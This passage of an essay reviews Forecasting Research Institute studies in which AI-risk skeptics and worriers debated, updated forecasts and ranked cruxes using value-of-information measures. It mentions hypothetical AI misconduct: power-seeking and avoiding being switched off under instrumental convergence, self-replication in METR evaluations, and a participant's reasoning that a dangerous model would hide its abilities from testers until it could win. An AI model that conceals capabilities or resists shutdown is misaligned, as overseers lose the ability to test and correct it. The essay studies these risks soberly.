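The institute designed its second project partly to answer these complaints. From April 1 to May 31, 2023, eleven skeptics and eleven worriers worked only on AI risk. The institute chose skeptics who had explained their forecasts well in the tournament and had worked well with others. For the worriers, it looked for people who could present the case for risk clearly, and it extended its search to research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

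The skeptics prepared by reading material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, including *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by the foundation's Holden Karnofsky. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when a conversation turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other camp. The two people summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, or roughly three per person. There were eleven skeptics and eleven worriers, so most of the 121 possible pairs never had a moderated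 conversation.

The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to ten hours. The median skeptic worked 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median worrier worked 31. The worriers had no comparable reading list from the skeptical side. The project was therefore a much better test of whether thorough exposure to the opposing case would change skeptics' minds than of whether it would change worriers' minds.

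In one exchange on the forum in April, a skeptic with the alias Eve posted an essay attacking "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Eve argued that this leads to disaster only if the goal has no limit. Engineers normally use regularization, which makes small and simple solutions part of the goal. A machine with the goal of making a lot of paper clips, quickly and without spending too much, would make a billion in six months rather than a quadrillion in a year. It might still steal, evade taxes or ignore safety rules until it killed someone, but it would have no reason to end the world.

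Wesley, a worrier, replied that most researchers who fear AI don't hold the view under attack. Wesley linked to one paper whose results on power-seeking also covered systems with limited goals, and to another that made a more current case for concern. Wesley also asked whether the stealing and lawbreaking that the essay conceded would differ in kind from a takeover if the system was powerful enough.

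Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching" and complained that the paper never mentioned regularization. Wesley answered that the results applied to regularized systems whether or not the word appeared. They seem to have been talking about different papers, since Eve's complaint linked to the second and Wesley was defending the first. On the fourth day Eve took the blame for the heated tone and proposed two narrower questions: whether the examples in the second paper showed real power-seeking or only systems exploiting a badly specified goal, and how much danger would follow. Wesley welcomed this and suggested looking for a precise crux, but neither had given up the original point.

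### Whether each side could state the other's case

In a survey after the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how each camp described its own case with how the other camp described it.

The two accounts matched fairly well. Worriers knew that skeptics thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for risk rests on theory with little evidence behind it. They also knew that skeptics expected people to notice the danger and deal with it in time. Skeptics could explain the worriers' arguments that AI was progressing faster than most people had predicted, that nobody knew how to make advanced systems reliably pursue human aims, and that competition might push developers to be careless. They understood why worriers distrusted historical base rates for something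 so new. One skeptic wrote in the voice of an irritated worrier, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Each camp's summaries of the other side also missed something. Worriers argued that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, which mirrors the skeptics' favorite argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Yet the skeptics' summaries, as the researchers grouped them, didn't include the worriers' version. The worriers' summaries had no separate entry for the skeptics' view that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous, although a few worriers did mention that deploying AI across the economy could take a long time.

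Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding and lack of engagement as explanations for the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The researchers themselves judged how closely each camp's imitations of the other's arguments resembled the genuine ones, and listing an opponent's arguments is easier than seeing why the opponent finds them convincing. A harder test would mix the imitations with genuine arguments and ask members of each camp to pick out the imitations.

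The researchers asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but didn't directly ask whether it had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven worriers said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three worriers were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Even so, the survey makes it hard to maintain that these skeptics gave low forecasts because they had never encountered the case for risk, which Alexander had suspected of many people in the tournament.

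### Who changed their forecast, and why

The median worrier's forecast of existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20% over the two months, and the median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about a fifth, nearly all of it because the worriers' median fell. Measured in doublings of the odds, the gap shrank by only about 8%, from 8.4 to 7.7.

Each median moved because of a single person. The worriers' median would have stayed at 25% if the worrier in sixth place had not gone from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median would have stayed at 0.10% if one skeptic had not gone from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worriers' mean fell by about five percentage points, but the skeptics' mean also fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so by that measure the skeptics moved slightly away from the worriers.

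Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's forecasts and stated reasons. Five worriers and one skeptic ended where they began, and another skeptic only corrected a typing error. The other fifteen changed as follows:

| Camp | Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 65% | 55% | Discussions and quick forecasts made an AI takeover without extinction seem likelier |
| Worrier | 60% | 30% | Public concern had grown, so a slowdown looked more feasible |
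| Worrier | 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| Worrier | 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans' effect on related species looked less bleak |
| Worrier | 21% | 18% | US and EU regulation seemed likely to help |
| Worrier | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Went up after a discussion, then down because regulation might stall AI |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with other calculations |
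| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The transition to AI supremacy looked risky, and AI might not care about people |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been hedging upward |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | AI's path was uncertain, and people might come to depend on it |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | Went up after reconsidering the definition and AI developers' fears, then partly back down |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | Went down without explanation, then up because most others were higher |
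| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected to raise it later, so raised it now |

Six worriers lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited how the public and policymakers were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, shortly before the project began, and public concern and talk of regulation grew in the following weeks. The worrier who halved their forecast from 60% to 30% described a shift in public opinion that culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures". The worrier whose change set the new median also credited outside events. If that explanation is accurate, the discussions contributed nothing to the median's fall from 25% to 20%.

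The third case is less clear. The worrier who went from 21% to 18% said the change came mainly from thinking more deeply about regulation, which their first forecast had largely left out. The researchers count this as a response to policy. But the project asked participants to forecast whether governments would regulate AI, and that question could have prompted the extra thought as easily as the news.

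Only two people described a change that clearly came from an argument associated with the other side. One was the worrier who began at 65%, who came to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a while, after forum discussions and the quick forecasting exercises. For example, an AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep people alive to trade with distant aliens. This worrier now gave about a 10% chance to a takeover without extinction. The skeptics' point that AI might not kill everyone had apparently been persuasive, but this worrier still thought humanity would probably lose control.

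The other was the skeptic who began at 3%. This skeptic raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence after discussing it and learning that someone was much more worried than the skeptic had assumed. They kept thinking about it after the project formally ended and lowered their estimate again, because they expected regulation and growing secrecy among developers to slow the technology. Comparing only the first and last forecasts would show a skeptic who became more skeptical, and would miss the argument that had raised the estimate in between. The prospect of regulation lowered forecasts in both camps, but worriers thought it would make AI safer, while this skeptic thought it would make AI stagnate.

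Three other skeptics connected a change in their forecast with the exchange in some way, though not with an opponent's argument. One doubled a very low forecast because most people's were higher, and gave the reason as "Wisdom of the crowds." Another changed their forecast twice because they understood the question better, not because they had changed their mind about AI. They first raised it on realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed much later. Later, while preparing for a call, they worked out that an economic collapse would have to kill at least 85% of the population to count as an existential catastrophe, and lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

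The third skeptic began at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, they estimated a 50% or so chance that their forecast would change over the next seven years, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. They realized this meant their forecast was already too low, so they multiplied it by ten, and then by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Apart from the corrected typo, this hundredfold rise was the largest proportional change anyone made. It left the skeptic at one in a million and had no visible effect on the group's mean or median.

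The skeptic who rose from 0.4% to 1.1% made the largest upward move in percentage points. This person had come to worry about a period when AI systems would have growing control over people without yet being clearly superior, and compared it to the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. They had also become more open to the idea that an AI might feel no connection with humanity. Both ideas would have fit the worriers' arguments, but the skeptic attributed the change only to "considerable thought".

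### Selection, chance and the news

People's explanations of why they changed their minds aren't fully reliable, and the project had no control group to check them against. The institute could have asked a second set of skeptics and worriers for forecasts in April and again at the end of May, with no discussions in between. If those worriers had also lowered their forecasts by about five points, the news would be the likely cause. Without that comparison, the discussions could have influenced participants less or more than they reported. Skeptics had argued throughout the project that people would react to a growing threat from AI. A worrier who had heard this for weeks may have taken the new interest in regulation more seriously because of it, and still named the regulation as the reason.

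The way the institute picked its participants could also have made the arguments look either more or less persuasive than they are. People selected for extreme views tend to give somewhat less extreme answers when asked again, even if nothing has happened in the meantime, so a little convergence would be expected without any persuasion. But people with firm, well-developed opinions on AI risk are probably harder to move than most. The result is weak evidence of how an undecided legislator or student would respond to the same two months of argument.

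Chance is a better explanation for the skeptics' changes than for the worriers'. Leaving out the typo, five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, about what coin tosses would produce. All six worriers who changed their estimates lowered them. If each had been as likely to go up as down, independently of the others, the probability of that would be one in 64. They weren't independent, since they were reading the same forum and the same news, but the downward shift looks real even if its cause is uncertain.

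The skeptics' small movement is more telling because they were exposed to more of the opposing arguments. They did the assigned reading, questioned outside specialists and typically put in more than twice as many hours as the worriers. They started with low forecasts but could have raised them a lot if they had found the arguments better than they expected, which most of them evidently did not. The worriers had less exposure to the opposing case, so the fact that they stayed well above 10% is weaker evidence that the skeptics' arguments can't persuade them.

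Modest movement is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey asking scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but the skeptics and worriers had no experimental results to examine. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that reading comments and talking gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

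## Cruxes: future events that would bring two people closer or push them apart

Discussion in 2023 gave the skeptics and worriers little new evidence about what AI will do, but events over the following years would provide some. The researchers therefore also looked for cruxes, nearer-term events whose outcome would change participants' forecasts of catastrophe. All but one would be settled by 2030. The most promising crux could be expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical worrier, with most of that reduction coming from the case in which the event does not happen.

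### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, many of them in forum threads and one-on-one calls. Every two weeks, the staff quickly turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 "flash" questions. Participants spent about an hour each on four more questions and explained their reasoning. Three were more careful versions of flash questions, and the fourth asked about explosive economic growth by 2070.

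For each event C, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe (U) would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if C didn't happen, which saved participants time but can magnify small errors. Suppose a worrier who puts the overall risk at 25% thinks an event is 80% likely and says the risk would be 27% if it happened. The implied risk if it doesn't happen is 17%. If the same worrier had said 28% instead of 27%, the implied risk would be 13%, four points lower.

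Rosenberg and colleagues dropped six of the 647 sets of forecasts because they implied a negative probability and the participants hadn't fixed them when asked. They dropped seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%, which they took to be mistakes.

### How much one person would learn

A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Someone who is sure an event won't happen doesn't expect to learn anything by waiting to see, however alarming the event would be. Value of information (VOI) combines the two. It is how much a person expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer to a crux:

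VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are in base 10. The formula comes from the log score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Someone who gave 20% to an event that happens scores −0.70, and someone who gave it 28% scores −0.55, which is better because it is closer to zero. If 28% is the right probability, KL(28% ‖ 20%) is how much the score improves on average when a forecaster moves from 20% to 28%. VOI averages that improvement over the two possible answers to the crux.

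Alice, the imaginary forecaster in the earlier example, puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives her crux a 35% chance, and would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. For the first case:

KL(28% ‖ 20%) = 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797

The same calculation for 15.7% gives 0.00267. Weighting the two by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045.

That number should be compared with the most Alice could learn. A perfect crux would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, moving her to 100% or 0%. Its VOI would be 0.217, so her actual crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. A crux can score this low and still matter, since most people would call Alice's move from 20% to 28% a real change of mind.

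The maximum also depends on a person's starting probability. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain of the answer and has little left to learn. Skeptics' raw scores are therefore almost always tiny, so it makes more sense to compare the camps by each score's share of the maximum.

### Whether the answer would bring two people together

A crux can teach both people a lot and still leave them further apart. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement:

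VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if C does not happen]

D is the disagreement between two forecasts a and b, measured in both directions as KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a). It equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds, so it depends on both the gap in percentage points and the ratio of their odds. A crux is called convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative.

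The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so the formula needs a compromise value. Rosenberg and colleagues convert each person's probability into odds, multiply the two odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability.

One example involves Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a worrier (both names are aliases). Their crux is whether METR or a similar group will report by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Blake thinks such a report is 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which gives a compromise of 22.2%.

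| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Weighting the last two values of D by 22.2% and 77.8% gives an expected disagreement of 0.466. The VOD is therefore about 0.026, or roughly 5% of the present disagreement. When all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a worrier are ranked by that percentage for this question, Blake and Yael are the median pair.

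Rosenberg and colleagues say the gap should shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a narrowing of about 1.2 points. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.7, a narrowing of about 1.0 point. Their number seems to come from applying the 5.35% reduction in D to the gap in points, but D and the gap are different quantities.

Yael doesn't expect even that much narrowing. Using Yael's 31.5% probability for the finding, the gap averages 22.7 points, the same as at the start, because a consistent person can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction and Blake's forecast hardly moves. Using Blake's 15%, the gap averages 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from including Blake's doubts about the finding in the calculation.

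This suggests a rough rule for pairs in which the skeptic's forecast will stay near zero whatever happens. When the worrier thinks an event is likelier than the skeptic does, it will count as convergent if it would alarm the worrier and divergent if it would reassure the worrier. The rule accounts for much of what the project found.

### What would change each side's mind

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the most informative questions about the years up to 2030. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not fit together the way one person's answers would.

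| Event | Worriers: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Skeptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
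| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

Of the events that could happen by 2030, each camp would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. Worriers would learn most from the views of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably pursue human aims. That question scored 2.43% of the maximum for the median worrier and zero for the median skeptic. Skeptics would learn most from the views of superforecasters, which scored 1.15% of the maximum for them and 0.43% for worriers. Worriers would therefore take some notice if superforecasters became alarmed, but most skeptics would ignore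 alignment researchers changing their minds. One skeptic explained that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me."

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of opinion among people they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, so participants probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers. Even so, cruxes of this kind are less helpful than they look, because a skeptic who names the superforecasters as a crux hasn't said what evidence would persuade them. The skeptics' result is also based on little data. The superforecaster question lost four sets of answers for incoherence, more than any other, and only seven skeptics were left.

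Apart from the influence of their peers, different questions mattered to the two groups. Four of the worriers' top five questions concerned alignment or the appearance of misaligned abilities. Skeptics cared more about lethal technology and about AI caught seeking power, for example by swaying an election on its own initiative. Many skeptics thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is so hard, so they would want to know whether it was becoming easier. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median worrier's risk estimate to 2%, but most skeptics had never found the theoretical case for danger persuasive, so it would hardly change their estimates.

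Six questions had no value at all to the median member of either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030;
- whether AI alone would write five review articles in reasonably prominent journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten;
- whether at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models in different domains developing convergent goals such as self-preservation;
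- whether 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals;
- whether the share of one US party's supporters who call AI a top priority would be at least double the other's;
- whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

Several of these come up often in public arguments about AI. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and catastrophe, and pointed out that the US had grown by 4% a year before, as in the late 1990s. The two questions about convergent goals probably failed because of their wording, since both camps considered the underlying idea important. One worrier thought such examples would be easy to produce and wouldn't learn much from them. A median of zero means that at least half of those who answered wouldn't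 have changed their forecast, though others might have.

Some people would also learn much more than the medians suggest, from questions that others found uninformative. The median value of each participant's own best question was 5.3% of the maximum for worriers and 9.5% for skeptics. For example, a question would reach the skeptics' figure for someone at 1% if they thought the event was 20% likely and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. Both medians are probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of more than thirty quick answers for each person tends to select answers in which error made the question look important.

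### The finding most likely to narrow the gap

The METR question was the strongest convergent crux. It came first for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, while the next question came first for seven. It also illustrates a difference between the camps that appeared throughout the project. Skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments for danger but said they would respond to a demonstration. Worriers expected dangerous abilities to appear and would be somewhat relieved if years of progress went by without them.

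This crux would usually move Blake and Yael in the same direction, although people often expect a good crux to make opponents meet in the middle. If evaluators report the abilities, both become more worried, Yael by much more, and the gap between them grows by almost eight points. The gap narrows only if evaluators never report them. Both think this is more likely, so the question counts as convergent.

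A positive finding could still sharply raise some skeptics' forecasts. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, reasoning that models with these abilities would be hard to control and on their way to acting independently. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, writing that "an AGI [artificial general intelligence] virus is an incredibly scary thing." But Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, and Gus gave it 3.5%. Most skeptics would move much less. James thought that a model might barely pass the test, that nothing in the question required it to harm anyone, and that a positive result would probably spur people to build better safeguards. It is uncertain how far the median skeptic would move, because Rosenberg and colleagues report the median forecast after a positive finding as 1% in their main results and 0.25% in an appendix.

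Worriers disagreed about whether a positive result should raise or lower their forecasts. Five would raise theirs by 5 to 20 points, some because the result would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Zoe would be a little less worried, since it would show that evaluators were doing their job well. Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that nobody sensible would run such a test on a powerful model in an open environment, and that a dangerous model clever enough to pass would hide its abilities until it could win. Ume therefore thought that a model that openly showed its abilities would most likely be one that humans had successfully aligned.

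How much this crux could narrow disagreement depends heavily on the pair. For Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a worrier at 30%, the expected reduction is 23%. Flint gives the finding a 1% chance and Riley gives it 55%, so the compromise probability is 10%. If the finding doesn't come, which is 90% likely under that compromise, Riley drops to 24%. Because Flint and Riley disagree so much about whether the finding will come, the outcome by 2030 will surprise one of them much more than the other.

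Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each side expects the other to learn. They kept the skeptics' own changes of forecast but replaced the skeptics' probability for the event with the worriers'. On the METR question, this raised the median skeptic's VOI about 120-fold. In effect, the worriers expect the skeptics to be surprised by an event that the skeptics consider very unlikely. The researchers suggest that the two sides could bet against each other on differences like this.

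### Events that would widen the gap

The most divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. Among the cruxes due to be settled by 2030, worriers found this one the most informative. In the median pair for this question, Riley puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, puts it at one in a billion. Riley gives a 20% chance that enough of the researchers will report halving their estimates, and Claire gives 1%. If they did, Riley's forecast of catastrophe would fall to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 34%. Claire's wouldn't change either way.

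Good news from the researchers would halve the gap. But Riley gives that news a 20% chance and Claire gives it 1%, and the compromise between them is only about 5%, so the likely result is that nothing reassuring happens and Riley becomes more worried. Their disagreement is expected to grow by 10% on the D scale, from 30 points to about 32.9. The published figure is 33.1, apparently because of the same shortcut as before. Claire's figure of one in a billion seems to be the one a skeptic later corrected to one in a million, calling it a typing error. Redoing the calculation with one in a million gives a 10.8% increase instead of 10.3%, so the correction makes little difference.

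Several other events that would comfort worriers were also divergent, including an international pause in AI research lasting at least six months, a collapse in AI investment, and a language model that provably never describes violence. The median worrier thought each of these events somewhat more likely than the median skeptic did. If they don't happen, worriers will lose a source of hope, and most skeptics will have no new reason to change their minds.

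The divergent cruxes make it hard to predict that time alone will bring the camps together. By 2030, participants will know the answers to both the convergent and the divergent questions. Evaluators might find nothing dangerous while alignment researchers stay just as worried. The first result alone would lower Riley's estimate from 30% to 24%, and the second alone would raise it from 30% to about 34%.

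### Why explosive growth divides both camps

The question with the longest time horizon was whether, in some year up to 2070, the world economy would be at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. Economists and AI researchers often debate whether AI could cause such growth, and the two camps' forecasts did not overlap. Worriers gave it a probability between 15% and 75%, with a median of 43%. Skeptics gave it between 0.1% and 11.2%, with a median of 2%.

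The question about growth was the most informative of all 37 for worriers, at 8.9% of the maximum, but it scored only 0.02% for the median skeptic. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a good or a bad sign. Ten of the 22 would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Both groups were split. Five worriers would raise their forecasts and six would lower them, while five skeptics would raise theirs, two would lower them and four wouldn't change them.

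Explosive growth would push Vincent and Stella further apart, even though both are worriers. Vincent thinks economically useful AI and world-ending AI have a lot in common, and would put the risk at 60% after such growth and 14% without it. Stella would put it at 1% after the growth and 20% without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took a positive answer to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. A later catastrophe would then require those control methods to fail on newer systems and the older systems to be unable to help. Their overall forecasts work out to 30% and 10%, but if the growth happens, they will be 59 points apart, further than most skeptics are from most worriers.

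The question was divergent between the camps, with the median pair's disagreement expected to widen by 5%. That result depended on one person. Every worrier thought the growth more likely than every skeptic did, so the rough rule applies to nearly every pair, and the six worriers whom growth would reassure account for 66 of the 121 pairs. If one of those six had been alarmed instead, most pairs would probably have converged and the median would have changed sign.

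Even if a skeptic and a worrier, or two worriers, agreed on when growth will take off, they would still have to work out what that implied.

### Whether interviews can produce better questions

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 project may have missed the best cruxes, and they invite readers to suggest better ones. They also suggest that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. That is true only if the two people roughly agree on how likely the event is. In their invented example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. A single question about economic growth would remove 99% of their disagreement, because Alice thinks the growth is very unlikely and Bob doesn't.

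McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more systematic way to find informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The interviewees then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. Linking these events produces a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

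The interviews yielded 75 questions about future events. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a comparable record, estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance alone would produce only about one time in 40. Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

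The possibility that AI causes deaths on a large scale and society responds ineffectually scored highest, at 6.3% of the maximum. A set of events in which AI systems take away people's rights by 2030 was second, at 3.6%. These include, for example, freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of its voters from voting in a national election. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

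The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because questions from public platforms are easy to beat. People mostly write and answer those questions because the events matter or are interesting in themselves, and rarely to find out what the events would imply about extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, all relatively skeptical. They show which questions would inform skeptics, but those questions won't necessarily bring skeptics closer to worriers. Worriers might also rank the same questions quite differently. Indeed, the superforecasters tended to favor questions about concrete harm, while the experts were also interested in advanced abilities and in whether AI had been aligned, much as in the 2023 project.

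Still, a ninefold improvement suggests that asking people what would change their minds is better than relying on whatever is popular. The main drawback is the work of conducting more than 20 interviews and writing 75 precise questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for part of this. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative earlier events from the study, and the risk of extinction with and without each event.

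When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Will Aldred questioned one result. The experts seemed to think extinction was more than twice as likely if AI took away people's rights on a large scale as if it didn't. Aldred agreed that such an event would suggest AI was dangerous, but said it might also frighten leaders into acting and so reduce the overall risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that people might not expect this kind of warning to provoke a strong response. It added that the worriers in the 2023 project, many of whom had also taken part in this study, would lower their forecasts if AI caused two disasters of increasing size.

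### How far to trust the rankings

The worriers gave that last answer only when they had time to think. In the ten-minute version of the question about two escalating disasters, their median forecast of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't, which made the disasters one of the most alarming events on the list. In the one-hour version, which defined the disasters almost identically, the median was 17% if they happened and still 23% if they didn't, which made them reassuring. Even after an hour, one worrier put the chance of catastrophe after the disasters at 90% and another put it at 6%.

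A question about US policy was just as unstable. The flash version asked whether the government would be carrying out at least four of twelve proposals by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The median worrier thought this 65% likely and the median skeptic 15%, and the question was strongly divergent. The one-hour version required at least five of the twelve, which should have been harder to achieve. The worriers' median fell to 36%, but the skeptics' rose to 50%, and the question no longer had any real effect on the disagreement. News about regulation that spring, or a different set of respondents, may explain some of the change. For 33 of the 37 questions, there was only a ten-minute flash version.

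Each group also had only eleven members, and as few as five worriers answered some of the flash questions. To see how much the VOI rankings depended on who took part, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions again. Among worriers, the questions about explosive growth and the opinions of alignment researchers stayed near the top in almost every draw. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws. Most of the order below these questions was noise. The finding that each camp looks to its own peers is therefore more reliable than any claim that the seventh question on a list is better than the twelfth.

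Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the events they examined up to 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement about 2100, but they tested each event separately and never asked what participants would think if several happened together. The separate effects can't simply be added up, because one event can make another more likely. If evaluators find that models can replicate themselves, for example, it is also more likely that AI will write and release better AI without permission, so someone who knew about the first would be less surprised by the second. If the two always occurred together, learning about the second would give that person no new information.

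Events can also matter more in combination than they would alone. A skeptic might not worry about a model that can copy itself, because people would switch it off, or about a weak government response, because nothing dangerous was happening yet, but could be very worried by both at once. Many skeptics thought a catastrophe would need a long series of things to go wrong, and someone who reasons that way should respond much more strongly to several failures than to any one of them. By 2030 participants will know the answers to 36 of the questions, so they will be reacting to a combination of events. Nobody knows how much that would change their views, and 70 years of the period they disagree about would still lie ahead.

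## What people still dispute when told to assume the same AI progress

A described future can combine many events, unlike the separate questions of the 2023 project, so people have to say what they would expect if AI became very capable in many ways at once. In two more recent studies, groups with different outlooks were asked to assume the same progress. Participants in both studies assumed that very capable AI had arrived but still disagreed about what it would do to the world. Neither study chose people for their views on existential catastrophe or asked for its probability, so both are only indirect evidence about skeptics and worriers.

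### Whether AI would speed up its own development

*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight domain experts who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress. They estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and how likely such an acceleration was to have extreme effects on society.

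To make "triple in speed" scorable, the researchers used "effective compute", a single number that combines computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. No single test can compare models that far apart in ability, so the question relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

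The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The researchers then asked participants what chance they would give it if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, who evidently doubted that AI would become that capable so soon. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI reaches this level, can consistently give AI at most a 44% chance of reaching it.

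The experts' median hardly changed, which could mean that they already expected AI to reach this level or that they thought such AI would make little difference to the pace of progress. These explanations have very different implications.

Other assumptions worked less well. Many participants already expected AI to beat people by 2027 at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, so assuming it had done so gave them little new information. The strongest assumption was that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. The convergence therefore depended on the level of ability participants assumed, and a more impressive level produced more disagreement.

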